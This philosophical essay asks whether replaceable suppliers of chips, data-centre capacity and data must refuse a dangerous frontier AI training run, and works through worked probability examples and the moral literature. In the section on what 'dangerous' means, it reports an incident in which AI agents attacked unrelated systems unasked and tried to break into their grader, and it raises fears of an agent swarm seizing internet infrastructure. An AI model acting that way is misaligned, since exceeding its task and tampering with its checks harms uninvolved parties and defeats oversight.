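# Do replaceable suppliers have a duty to refuse dangerous AI training?

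## Who supplies a frontier training run, and what the question is

A frontier training run is the training of an AI model at or near the greatest capability yet reached. The company that carries out the run, the developer, rarely owns everything it needs. It buys or rents computer chips, space and power in data centres, and much of the training data, and its suppliers could refuse to provide them. Suppose the run is dangerous, but no single supplier's refusal would stop it because a competitor would take the order. People disagree about whether the supplier must still refuse.

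### What a run consumes

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting its data or completing set tasks. For a frontier model, this requires running a very large number of chips for weeks or months. The developer therefore needs large amounts of computing power ("compute") and data, and a different set of firms supplies each.

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. Cloud operators such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud install the chips in data centres and rent them out. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places all of these firms "upstream" of the developer, meaning that they provide inputs that materially enable its work. Data vendors such as Scale AI and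 Mercor are also upstream. They find, prepare and label training data, and employ people to do much of this work. Publishers supply text by licensing their archives, although developers have also collected a great deal of published text without permission.

Cen and colleagues mapped how these firms connect by extracting relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, and one supplier can serve several competing developers. Scale AI, for example, has prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a vendor that turned away one developer might go on working for three of its rivals. The network is limited as evidence about replaceability because public documents omit private deals and, more importantly, because a record of who sells to whom doesn't show who has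 spare capacity. A few firms dominate some layers of the industry, so the claim that "someone else would supply" needs checking for those layers.

Data's contribution to a finished model also seems harder to measure than compute's. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the mixing of datasets and models to a blended soup, because one cannot easily pick the components out of the final model. The paper leaves compute out of its analysis, but a cloud operator can at least count the megawatts and hours it provided. A data vendor can count what it delivered, but it will struggle to say which of the model's abilities came from that data. This difference will matter for any argument that ties a supplier's duty to the size of its contribution.

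### Firms that only sell, and firms that also invest or compete

A publisher that licenses its archive, or a landlord that leases out a building with a grid connection, usually has no interest in the model beyond its fee, but the largest suppliers of compute do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the clearest example, because it had to disclose its dealings before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported from the prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, keep a fee for reselling Claude to their own cloud customers, and sell models that compete with it (Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini). Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution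 partners, and competitors".

Chip companies have also invested in Anthropic. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in a private purchase of $26 billion of its stock, and Nvidia committed $10 billion of that, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

These ties change what a refusal would cost Amazon. Its shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so a refusal that hurt Anthropic would cost Amazon much more than lost rent. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. NDTV Profit, in *Anthropic IPO*, adds that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, but Amazon would presumably commit one if it simply stopped supplying. Although Amazon owns a seventh of Anthropic, its shares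 carry no votes and it has neither a board seat nor a board observer, so it has little formal say over what Anthropic trains. Any leverage it has comes mostly from the machines it supplies.

Rivalry also complicates the question. If Google declined to host a Claude training run for safety reasons, it would also hold back a competitor of Gemini, and it could use the idle chips for Gemini. Anthropic already warns its investors that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a conscientious refusal from a commercial one. Worse, the refusal might move the danger from one developer to another without reducing it. A firm that only sells is therefore the clearest test of the moral arguments. An investor or a rival has its own reasons both to supply and to refuse, and one has to separate those out before asking what it owes as a supplier.

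### What "dangerous" means, and who disputes it

A run is dangerous, in the sense relevant to the duty, if it carries a serious risk of catastrophe through loss of control or misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend and people cannot reliably stop it. Misuse means that people use the model for something like a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. Lost jobs and infringed copyrights may be real harms, but they do not make a run dangerous in this sense.

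People disagree sharply about which runs, if any, meet that standard. In September 2026 the disagreement became public and set several leading developers against the company that sells most of them their chips. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower gains in capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Amodei feared that this process could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody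 was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed that developers take enough time to make their models safe, rather than halt, with outside evaluators working inside each company to confirm it. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of development, and governments would do so later. Amodei even thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. On this view, only some frontier runs are too dangerous to rush.

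Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, wrote "Dario is right" (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Altman said that safety work and monitoring have significant costs, but he judged pacing well worth them (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*).

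Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, took the opposite view. He resigned in November, as NVIDIA announced. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else," he said in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end in 2030*, and he immediately added that companies should never ship unsafe products. He called predictions that AI might soon destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He also saw no need for new rules, arguing that market forces already push companies to make products that work safely. He wanted existing law on cybersecurity and liability for damage applied first, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning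 the calls for an AI slowdown*, by Huang and Isaac, reports a different complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said that a developer that wants to slow down can do so today, without waiting for the regulatory framework it prefers.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, and critics suspect the leading developers of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. But a suspect motive does not make an argument wrong. Amodei's incident happened, while the step from that incident to catastrophe is an extrapolation from how fast capabilities have been growing. Huang's "0% chance" applies only to the claim that the world will end in 2030, not to a lesser catastrophe such as the one Amodei described. The promise never to ship an unsafe product takes effect only after training is over, but the agents in the Hugging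 Face incident went wrong while working on a graded task. If the danger can arise before release, a test at release comes too late, and by then the supplier has already contributed to the training run.

Not all suppliers agreed with Nvidia. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which rents out computing capacity on a large scale, welcomed "deliberate pacing", as Huamani noted, but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. When Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom was asked whether the debate had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips, he said "No, not in the least", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

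Huang and Amodei agree more than the headlines suggested, since both accept that a developer should hold back a dangerous system. Business Today reported that Huang also said a company should pause if its AI development is becoming uncontrollable, fix the problem and then continue. The two differ over how often that situation arises and who should judge. Amodei's three steps assign work to developers, evaluators and governments, while Huang leaves the decision with the company that makes the product. Neither gives the firms that sell chips or electricity a role of their own, so what those firms have to do remains unsettled.

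### The question, and a run with four suppliers

If a training run is dangerous, and a supplier has good reason to believe that it is, what does the supplier owe when its refusal would not stop the run? The question is conditional, so someone who thinks, as Huang does, that no current run is dangerous can still answer it, and the answer would apply to them if a run ever were. Good reason to believe a run is dangerous may be hard to get, since a cloud operator sees only part of what its customers do on its machines, but that is a separate problem.

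A supplier is *redundant*, or replaceable, if its refusal alone would not stop the run, because others are able and willing to fill the gap. A competitor with idle chips is not a replacement if its policy forbids the work. A supplier is *pivotal* if its refusal would stop the run, given what the others do.

An invented case illustrates the difference. A training run needs 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity (operators commonly measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw). Four suppliers, A, B, C and D, can together offer 700 megawatts, and each is willing to sell whatever capacity the developer still needs.

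| Supplier | Can offer (MW) | Left for the run if this supplier alone refuses (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 450 |
| B | 200 | 500 |
| C | 150 | 550 |
| D | 100 | 600 |

Every number in the last column is above 400, so any three suppliers are enough and no single refusal stops the run. Each of the four firms is therefore redundant, including A, which is by far the largest.

If A has already refused, the other three have 450 megawatts left between them. A refusal by D would then leave 350, which is too little for the run to go ahead, and a refusal by B or C would stop it too. D has become pivotal even though it has the same 100 megawatts and the same customer as before. Whether a supplier is redundant depends on its situation, which other people's choices can change quickly.

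A firm's duty to refuse could be of two kinds. A *pro tanto duty* has real weight, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. An *all-things-considered duty* is what one must do once every reason has been weighed. D might have a pro tanto duty to refuse but still be permitted to supply if refusing would bankrupt it and put its staff out of work without improving safety. The claim that redundancy excuses D could therefore mean at least two things. Redundancy might remove the duty altogether, or it might leave the duty in place but make it easier for D's other reasons to outweigh it. The second claim is much weaker, and it would still require D to refuse whenever D would lose little by refusing.

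Finally, an action is *feasible* if it is within the power of an agent or a group, has a reasonable chance of success if they try, and would not impose losses they can't bear. Turning down the contract may well be feasible for D alone, but stopping the run is not. A and B could stop it together, since only 250 megawatts would remain without them. A *joint refusal* is a refusal by enough suppliers to stop or delay a run. A and B have the power to do this, but that alone does not make it feasible. A would need some reason to expect B to keep refusing when the developer offers a better price, and competition law may prevent the two from making an agreement.

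## The argument that refusing makes no difference

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended his country's arms exports. Britain could stop its defence industry if it wanted to, he said, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". The words come from Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, which credits them to The Mirror. They are a plain case of the *replacement excuse*: if I don't supply it, someone else will. A cloud operator with an order for a dangerous training run could reason in the same way:

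1. If the operator refuses, another firm will supply the same capacity.
2. The run will therefore go ahead, just as dangerously, whatever the operator does.
3. Harm counts against an act only if there would have been less harm had the agent acted otherwise.
4. So the danger of the run does not count against supplying it.
5. Supplying brings in money, and nothing else counts against it.
6. So the operator may supply.

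The argument depends on a factual claim and a moral claim. The factual claim is that if one firm refused, another would do the same work. The moral claim is that harm counts against an act only if the act makes a difference to that harm. Blair stated only the factual claim and left the moral one implicit.

Butterflies and Wheels argues that even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their consequences, must condemn an act with bad consequences whether or not someone else would have done it. That seems to be a mistake. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialists compare what happens if someone acts with what would have happened otherwise. If the two outcomes are equally bad, consequentialists have no grounds to condemn the act. The site makes a better point with the example of a group of young men, one of whom is determined to rob an old man. Most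 people would still blame a friend who committed the robbery first. That reaction needs an explanation, and philosophers have looked for one in both the factual claim and the moral claim behind the argument that refusing makes no difference.

### Glover on side effects

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the excuse an early and fairly sympathetic treatment in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who agrees that it would be better if nobody researched chemical weapons, but takes a job doing it because someone else would take it otherwise.

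Glover distinguishes this argument from the claim that one's act makes only a *small* difference. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers all still go hungry. Glover concludes that when harm builds up by degrees, each act causes its fraction of the total, even if nobody could perceive that fraction (the *principle of divisibility*). An election is different because it has a sharp threshold, and a vote that doesn't carry a candidate across it has no effect on who wins.

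Training inputs can be divisible or have a threshold. A data vendor whose material makes a model slightly more capable is like the bandit with his beans. A cloud operator is more like a voter if the training run needs a fixed amount of capacity, although in practice a developer that fell short might train for longer on fewer chips. But divisibility doesn't answer the excuse that someone else would supply the input. If another vendor delivers equivalent data the next day, the model ends up just as capable despite the refusal.

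Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help either. Glover borrows the philosopher David Lyons's reply that a full description of what the scientist does is "taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it", and that the outcome would be no worse if everyone did that.

Glover finds more promise in the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses could do useful research instead, which the rival applicant might not have done. A refusal on principle can slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job may also damage the scientist, especially one who plans to work slowly on purpose and so has to deceive an employer for years. Some side effects, which Glover calls *spirals*, reinforce themselves, as when people sell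 a currency because others are selling it. A cloud operator's public refusal could start a spiral if it made the next operator less isolated in refusing, and Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

But side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing and lose a great deal. When the side effects are too weak, Glover would accept the excuse that refusing makes no difference. He prefers this approach to a list of absolute prohibitions, and to the rule he draws from Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in evil. He adds that those who accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it, and admits to hiding this conclusion at the end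 of the essay.

This makes a supplier's duty depend on how visible the supplier is. A refusal by one of the largest cloud operators would be international news, while a small landlord with a grid connection might refuse without anyone noticing.

### Wrongs that people commit together

Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. If only the effects of single acts matter, neither acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This conclusion directly challenges the moral claim behind the excuse that refusing makes no difference.

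For single acts, Parfit keeps the ordinary view that harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. He also rejects dividing an outcome into shares. Suppose the weight of four people on a platform will raise a lift and save a hundred miners, and four volunteers are already on their way. If I join them as a fifth, my share of the rescue is twenty lives. If I go elsewhere, I can save ten people whom nobody else can reach. If I decided by counting shares, I would join the rescue and let the ten die. For the same reason, a supplier's share of the megawatts is a poor guide to what its refusal would achieve.

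Deciding who belongs to the harmful set is harder. Without some limit, the set could include anybody, since the victim would also have lived if the two gunmen *and Fred Astaire* had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The earlier example had a run that needs 400 megawatts and suppliers A (250), B (200), C (150) and D (100). A could stop the run together with any one of the others, and B and C could stop it without A, so there are four smallest groups. Parfit saw that his rule needs a further claim when there is more than one such group, as when five people stand on a platform that needs only four.

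Parfit adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is already large enough to do the good, just as nobody has a reason to pour water into a full cart. He makes this claim only about benefits. If it also applied to harms, it would excuse both gunmen, since each could say that the other was enough. It seems more natural to include D, because D and A together could have stopped the run, but that would amend Parfit's rule in a way he doesn't argue for.

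In his account of people who jointly cause suffering, one condition for each person to be acting wrongly is that they believe enough others will take part. A supplier that excuses itself by pointing to willing rivals therefore admits that it meets this condition.

Parfit does allow an exception. Suppose that X has already given a man a painful and fatal poison, and that Y can save someone else only by an act that will also kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and doesn't count Y among those who harm the man. This exception usually doesn't cover a supplier that claims to be doing some good with a disaster others have made certain, because the other suppliers can still change their minds.

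### The chance that a refusal stops the run

Kagan accepts the moral claim but disputes the factual one. His example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of birds that farms raise and kill, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 birds, so the expected effect of each purchase is the suffering of one bird.

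More generally, suppose *n* people act, one of the acts triggers a total harm *B*, and the acts together produce a total benefit *g*. Each act then has an expected harm of *B/n* and a benefit of *g/n*. If *B* is larger than *g*, each act does more harm than good in expectation, even though all but one are harmless. Parfit makes a similar point about nuclear engineers. If they ignored any fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day, there would soon be a catastrophe in a country with many reactors, each with many such components.

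In the four-supplier case, A is pivotal whenever the rivals that supply can't reach 400 megawatts without A but can with it. To find the chance of this, suppose that each of A's three rivals has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all three supply is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The chance that one particular rival refuses and the other two supply is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The chance that two particular rivals refuse and the third supplies is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the chance that all three refuse is 0.001.

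| Rivals that refuse | Probability | Left without A (MW) | Left with A (MW) | Is A pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 450 | 700 | No |
| B only | 0.081 | 250 | 500 | Yes |
| C only | 0.081 | 300 | 550 | Yes |
| D only | 0.081 | 350 | 600 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.009 | 100 | 350 | No |
| B and D | 0.009 | 150 | 400 | Yes |
| C and D | 0.009 | 200 | 450 | Yes |
| B, C and D | 0.001 | 0 | 250 | No |

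The "yes" rows add up to 3 × 0.081 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.261, so A has a 26.1% chance of being pivotal. D is pivotal only if A refuses while B and C supply. If B alone refuses, A and C still have exactly the 400 megawatts that the run needs. If any two of D's rivals refuse, adding D's 100 megawatts still leaves too little power for the run. So D's chance is 8.1%. The same method gives B and C 17.1% each.

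Deciding whether to refuse also requires an estimate of the harm. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $300 billion, the order of magnitude Amodei feared from a swarm of AI agents. The expected harm is then $3 billion. A's refusal would reduce it by 26.1%, or $783 million, and D's by 8.1%, or $243 million. If D stood to make $50 million from the contract, the expected harm it could prevent by refusing would be nearly five times its profit. On these figures, ordinary expected-value reasoning is enough to show that even the smallest of four redundant suppliers should refuse.

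The sum is correct only if stopping this run removes the danger. If there is an even chance that another developer would soon carry out an equally dangerous run, both figures halve.

### When the rivals' decisions are linked

The assumption that suppliers decide independently is convenient but probably false, because they read the same news, answer to some of the same regulators and hear the same warnings. In the extreme case, A's rivals all make the same decision, with a 10% chance that every rival refuses and a 90% chance that none does. Each rival still has a 10% chance of refusing, but no single supplier's decision ever determines whether the run has enough capacity. The run has plenty without A if the rivals supply it, and too little even with A if they refuse.

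Now suppose the link between the rivals' decisions is milder. There is a 20% chance that alarming evidence about the run comes out, and each rival refuses with a probability of 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall rate is still 10%. On average, A's chance of being pivotal falls from 26.1% to about 23%, and D's from 8.1% to about 7%. But a supplier that has seen the evidence shouldn't use the average, because once the evidence is out, A's chance is 57% and D's is 15%. So correlation makes refusing look less useful on average, but more useful when a supplier has good reason to think the run is dangerous, provided that its rivals have seen the same evidence.

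All these figures assume that one firm's decision doesn't affect its rivals' behaviour. If A's refusal does influence them, its effect can be much larger. Suppose that A refuses in public and this raises each rival's chance of refusing from 10% to 20%. The run then fails if any of the three refuses, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. If A had supplied, the probability of failure would have been only 1%, so A's refusal adds nearly 48 percentage points. This is a numerical example of one of Glover's spirals. A's refusal could also make its rivals less likely to refuse, because the developer will probably offer them more money. If that cuts each rival's chance of refusing to 2%, A's refusal adds only about 5 points.

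### Slack, and harms without a trigger

Budolfson (2020), in *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, doubts that reasoning like Kagan's works in real supply chains. Many firms stand between an American who buys beef and the rancher who raises the cattle, and each firm wastes a little, stores a little and tolerates some inefficiency. This slack can absorb the effect of one purchase before it reaches the ranch. Ranchers also base the size of their herds mainly on their land, their finances and the price of feed, and less on small changes in the price of cattle. Budolfson concludes that one person's expected effect on production is close to zero. On this view, it would be a mistake to treat the average effect of all purchases as the expected effect of one.

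Spare capacity matters just as much in the invented run. If a fifth supplier, E, can offer 250 megawatts and has the same 10% chance of refusing, D is pivotal only if A and E both refuse while B and C supply. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, a tenth of what it was without E. The expected harm that D's refusal prevents drops to about $24 million, less than the $50 million D would earn by supplying. A's chance of being pivotal falls to 3.5%, but its refusal still prevents about $105 million in expected harm. Whether a supplier ought to refuse can therefore depend on how much spare capacity other suppliers have, a question that can't be answered without the supply-chain data.

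The comparison with beef has limits. A shopper is one of many millions of buyers at the far end of a long supply chain. A company that rents a large block of chips to a developer is one of only a few suppliers and deals with the developer directly. If it refuses, there may not be enough spare chips elsewhere to replace the ones it withholds.

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, the philosopher Julia Nefsky rejected his claim that every problem of this kind contains a trigger, an act that tips the outcome from harmless to harmful. Kagan's method depends on there being one. Nefsky argued that in some cases each act may change things so slightly that no single act makes the outcome worse, although all of them together do. She also pointed out that the existence of a trigger doesn't show that any given act is bad in expectation, because the person acting may have good reason to think the trigger is far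 away. Kagan's own example supports this. If the butcher had a light that showed green whenever the next sale would trigger nothing, a customer who saw green could buy without affecting any chickens. Similarly, if D knows that A, B and C have signed binding contracts, it knows its own act will trigger nothing, and the 8.1% no longer applies.

Nefsky's doubt about triggers has less force here. It is strongest for harms like pain, since it is hard to see how a pain could get worse if nobody could feel the change. With a dangerous run, suppliers may instead be adding to the probability of a catastrophe, and Parfit remarks that one can doubt that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance. A data vendor that raises the risk from 1% to 1.001% has made a real difference, if nobody would have replaced its data. Nefsky's doubt about distance is harder to answer.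 Suppliers in a small market may know well what their rivals will do, and the better they know it, the less Kagan's reply can help.

### Counting the benefits of AI, and doubts about the danger

The calculation so far includes only the run's expected harm. A frontier model may also do a great deal of good, in medicine for example, and stopping the run would prevent that too. If the run's expected benefits are $2 billion and its expected harm is $3 billion, the net harm is $1 billion, and D's 8.1% chance of stopping the run is worth $81 million. If the benefits are $4 billion, D's refusal does $81 million of expected damage. Being redundant shrinks the good and the harm that a refusal can do by the same factor, so it can't turn a refusal that would be worthwhile for a pivotal supplier into a harmful one. It only makes the supplier's own costs more likely to outweigh the net good of refusing.

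Talbot (2017), in *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants*, disagrees that being replaceable weakens the reasons for and against an act equally. In Talbot's example, a lawyer expects that an equally able colleague would defend a guilty client if she didn't. This greatly weakens her reasons for taking the case but has much less effect on her reasons against it. A cloud operator in her position couldn't point to the diseases the model may help cure, because by its own argument the cures would come anyway. It would have little reason to supply besides its profit. But explaining why the reasons against supplying don't weaken in the same way requires assuming that contributing to a wrong matters even when it changes nothing, which is the subject of the next section.

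The calculation should also include doubt about the danger. If D thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero, as sceptics say, or 2%, its estimate should be 1%, and the figures above stand. If D is instead 90% confident that the sceptics are right, its estimate drops to 0.2% and the expected harm to $600 million, well below the $2 billion in benefits. So a supplier can take the possibility of disaster seriously and still have no duty to refuse.

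A developer that loses a supplier may start later, and that delay can reduce the expected harm. Suppose a six-month delay costs a twentieth of the $2 billion in benefits, or $100 million, but the developer uses the time for safety work that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.8%. That reduces the expected harm by $600 million. Refusing can therefore be worthwhile even if the run as a whole would do more good than harm, but only if the developer uses the delay for safety work.

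The weak point in this calculation is the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Parfit argues that no chance is too small to count when the stakes are very high. Taken literally, that lets anyone override a modest, certain benefit by describing a large enough disaster. The calculation is much more useful for showing which estimate a decision depends on than for producing a figure that a supplier could defend to its board.

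### Replaceability as advice, and how complete replacement is

Some philosophers have used replaceability to recommend work that others would avoid. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a doctor who saves ten lives a week working for a charity. If her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. An altruistic engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company probably causes no more carbon dioxide emissions than her replacement would have, and she can give away much of her salary. MacAskill argues that such a career can be ethically preferable to a harmless but badly paid one.

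He limits the argument to what someone has most altruistic reason to do, and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do. He also excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. In the simplest case, nobody ends up worse off than they would have been with the replacement. If someone does, the harm must be a foreseen side effect that the worker doesn't intend, and the good must be large enough to justify it. His historical model is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

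In each of these examples, the justification comes from what the person does with the position. A chip company that pays its profits to shareholders as usual can't use this justification, though one that spent its profits on preventing the catastrophe might be able to.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn objects that people who reason like this overestimate how fully others would replace them. Some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so someone who turns such a firm down leaves it with one worker fewer. Even where jobs are limited, hiring is so opaque that an outsider can rarely tell what would have happened. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that his group had never claimed that replacement was complete. He put the net effect at between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job for each one added.

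Kuhn's point also applies to computing power. D is redundant in the invented example because the training run needs only 400 megawatts. If the developer would use all 700 megawatts available, D's refusal would remove 100 megawatts that nobody replaces, and the model would come out later or be less capable. Prices can also lead to partial replacement, as later sections will show. The replacement excuse requires complete replacement, so a supplier whose contribution would be only mostly replaced is still responsible for the remainder.

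### When the replacement would be worse

The *worse-actor argument* goes further than the replacement excuse by claiming that a firm should supply, because the firm that would replace it would do more harm. The best-known example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's fictional chemist George, who is in poor health, has a family to support and objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work much more zealously. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which seems to tell George to take the job and treat his deepest commitments as just one consideration among others. MacAskill grants that these commitments give George a strong reason to decline, but points out that many people have no such commitment, or have one that rests on a mistake about what would best serve their aims.

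Scott Wisor, a philosopher who examined the argument in 2014, accepts it within limits. The person deciding must be able to foresee reliably that a worse actor will step in if they refuse, and that the results will be much worse. The job must also be one that only one of them can do, so that taking it keeps the other out. As the gap between the two outcomes grows, an otherwise wrong act becomes permissible, and if the gap is large enough, the act may become a duty. A small gap is not enough, so an officer ordered to massacre a thousand villagers has no duty to lead the attack merely because his deputy would kill the same thousand and break one more person's finger. Wisor also thinks that morality can never require the very worst acts, though it may permit them.

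One of his real cases is Talisman, a Canadian oil company with a stake in a venture in Sudan whose revenues helped pay for a civil war. Under pressure from human-rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to ONGC, an Indian company that such campaigners found harder to influence. Canada's government also lost some of its influence in Sudan.

A cloud operator might argue that it would guard the model against theft and watch how the developer uses its machines, and that its competitor would not. The earlier example of four suppliers and $3 billion of expected harm shows how much safer the operator would have to be, leaving the benefits out. If D supplies, the run goes ahead 97.2% of the time. If D refuses, it goes ahead 89.1% of the time, but suppose the risk is then higher because a more careless firm has taken D's place. The two options are equally bad when that higher risk is about 1.09%,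 against 1% with D. So D's safeguards would have to remove at least a twelfth of the danger before supplying became the better choice. That is a small reduction, but D would have to know its safeguards achieved it, and hardly anyone could estimate the risk of a training run to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Even when the argument succeeds, Wisor regards doing the work as morally objectionable and places demands on the supplier. It must say publicly that the work is wrong and that it would prefer that nobody did it. It must do the work to the highest standard it can, and press for rules that would also bind its competitors, so that the same choice comes up less often. If people are harmed, it owes a considerable share of the compensation. It must also act reluctantly, and a firm that keeps signing such contracts because a competitor would be worse is not acting reluctantly. To meet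 these demands, a cloud operator would have to publicly call its customer's project dangerous while hosting it, and lobby for limits on its own sales.

Few companies would accept those terms, but almost any could use the excuse that a worse rival would supply the training if it refused. Two rivals can each say this about the other, and both will supply. A firm has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, and it can rarely be proved wrong because nobody sees what the competitor would have done. Wisor suggests giving the argument less weight as confidence in the prediction falls, without ignoring it. That is sensible, but the company that profits from the prediction still judges how likely it is. An outsider can at least ask which rival the supplier has in mind, whether that rival has spare capacity, and which of the contract's safeguards the rival would have left out.

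## The argument that contributing is wrong even if it changes nothing

Many philosophers think that a firm can contribute to a result that would have happened anyway, and that knowingly contributing to another party's wrong counts against an act even when refusing would change nothing. They therefore reject the assumption behind the replacement excuse, that a supplier bears no responsibility for a training run that would have gone ahead without it. Talbot's view of the replaceable lawyer depends on something like this reasoning. It gives a cloud operator a duty to refuse only if a redundant supplier does contribute to the run and its contribution matters enough to outweigh what it would lose by refusing.

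### Causing what would have happened anyway

People ordinarily test for a cause by asking whether the result would have happened without it. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) describes a case where this test fails. Ten thousand strangers, acting separately, each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at the same moment, and ten would have been enough to kill him. He would still have died if any one stranger had not thrown a rock, so the ordinary test implies that no throw caused his death, which is hard to believe.

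The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the *NESS test* (for "necessary element of a sufficient set") for cases like this. A factor is a cause of a result if some set of the conditions actually present was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that factor. Each rock passes the test because it belongs to many groups of exactly ten, each of which would be too small without it.

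In the example from the earlier sections, a run needs 400 megawatts and the suppliers are A (250), B (200), C (150) and D (100). Suppose all four supply everything they have. B, C and D together provide 450 megawatts, which is enough, but B and C alone provide only 350. D is therefore a necessary element of the sufficient set B, C, D, and counts as a cause of the run. A, B and C also count as causes, because A and B are enough together, as are A and C, and each pair needs both its members to reach 400.

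The test gives a stranger answer if B drops out. A, C and D then supply 500 megawatts, but A and C alone have the 400 that the run needs, and no sufficient set needs D. So D is no longer a cause of the run, even though its machines do a fifth of the computing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) has a similar case about voting. One voter controls a block of eight votes, another controls a block of three, and neither can split the block. If both back the winner, only the first is a cause of the victory. This can't happen with rocks of equal size, because the throwers are interchangeable. The best remedy is probably to describe the result more precisely. D may not have caused the run to happen, but it caused the run to use 500 megawatts instead of 400, which presumably means it finishes sooner or produces a more capable model.

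More often, the rival that a supplier cites as its replacement is only waiting to supply. Suppose the developer buys 250 megawatts from A and 150 from C, while B and D are available but provide nothing. B's and D's megawatts are then not among the actual conditions, and the run needs both A's and C's. A is therefore a cause of the run, even though B would have been one instead if A had refused.

### How much each supplier contributed

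It takes little to be a cause, and the electricity company is one too. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern therefore treat responsibility as a matter of degree. They give a cause the score 1/(1+*k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter for the winner decided the election, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters in the majority scores 1.

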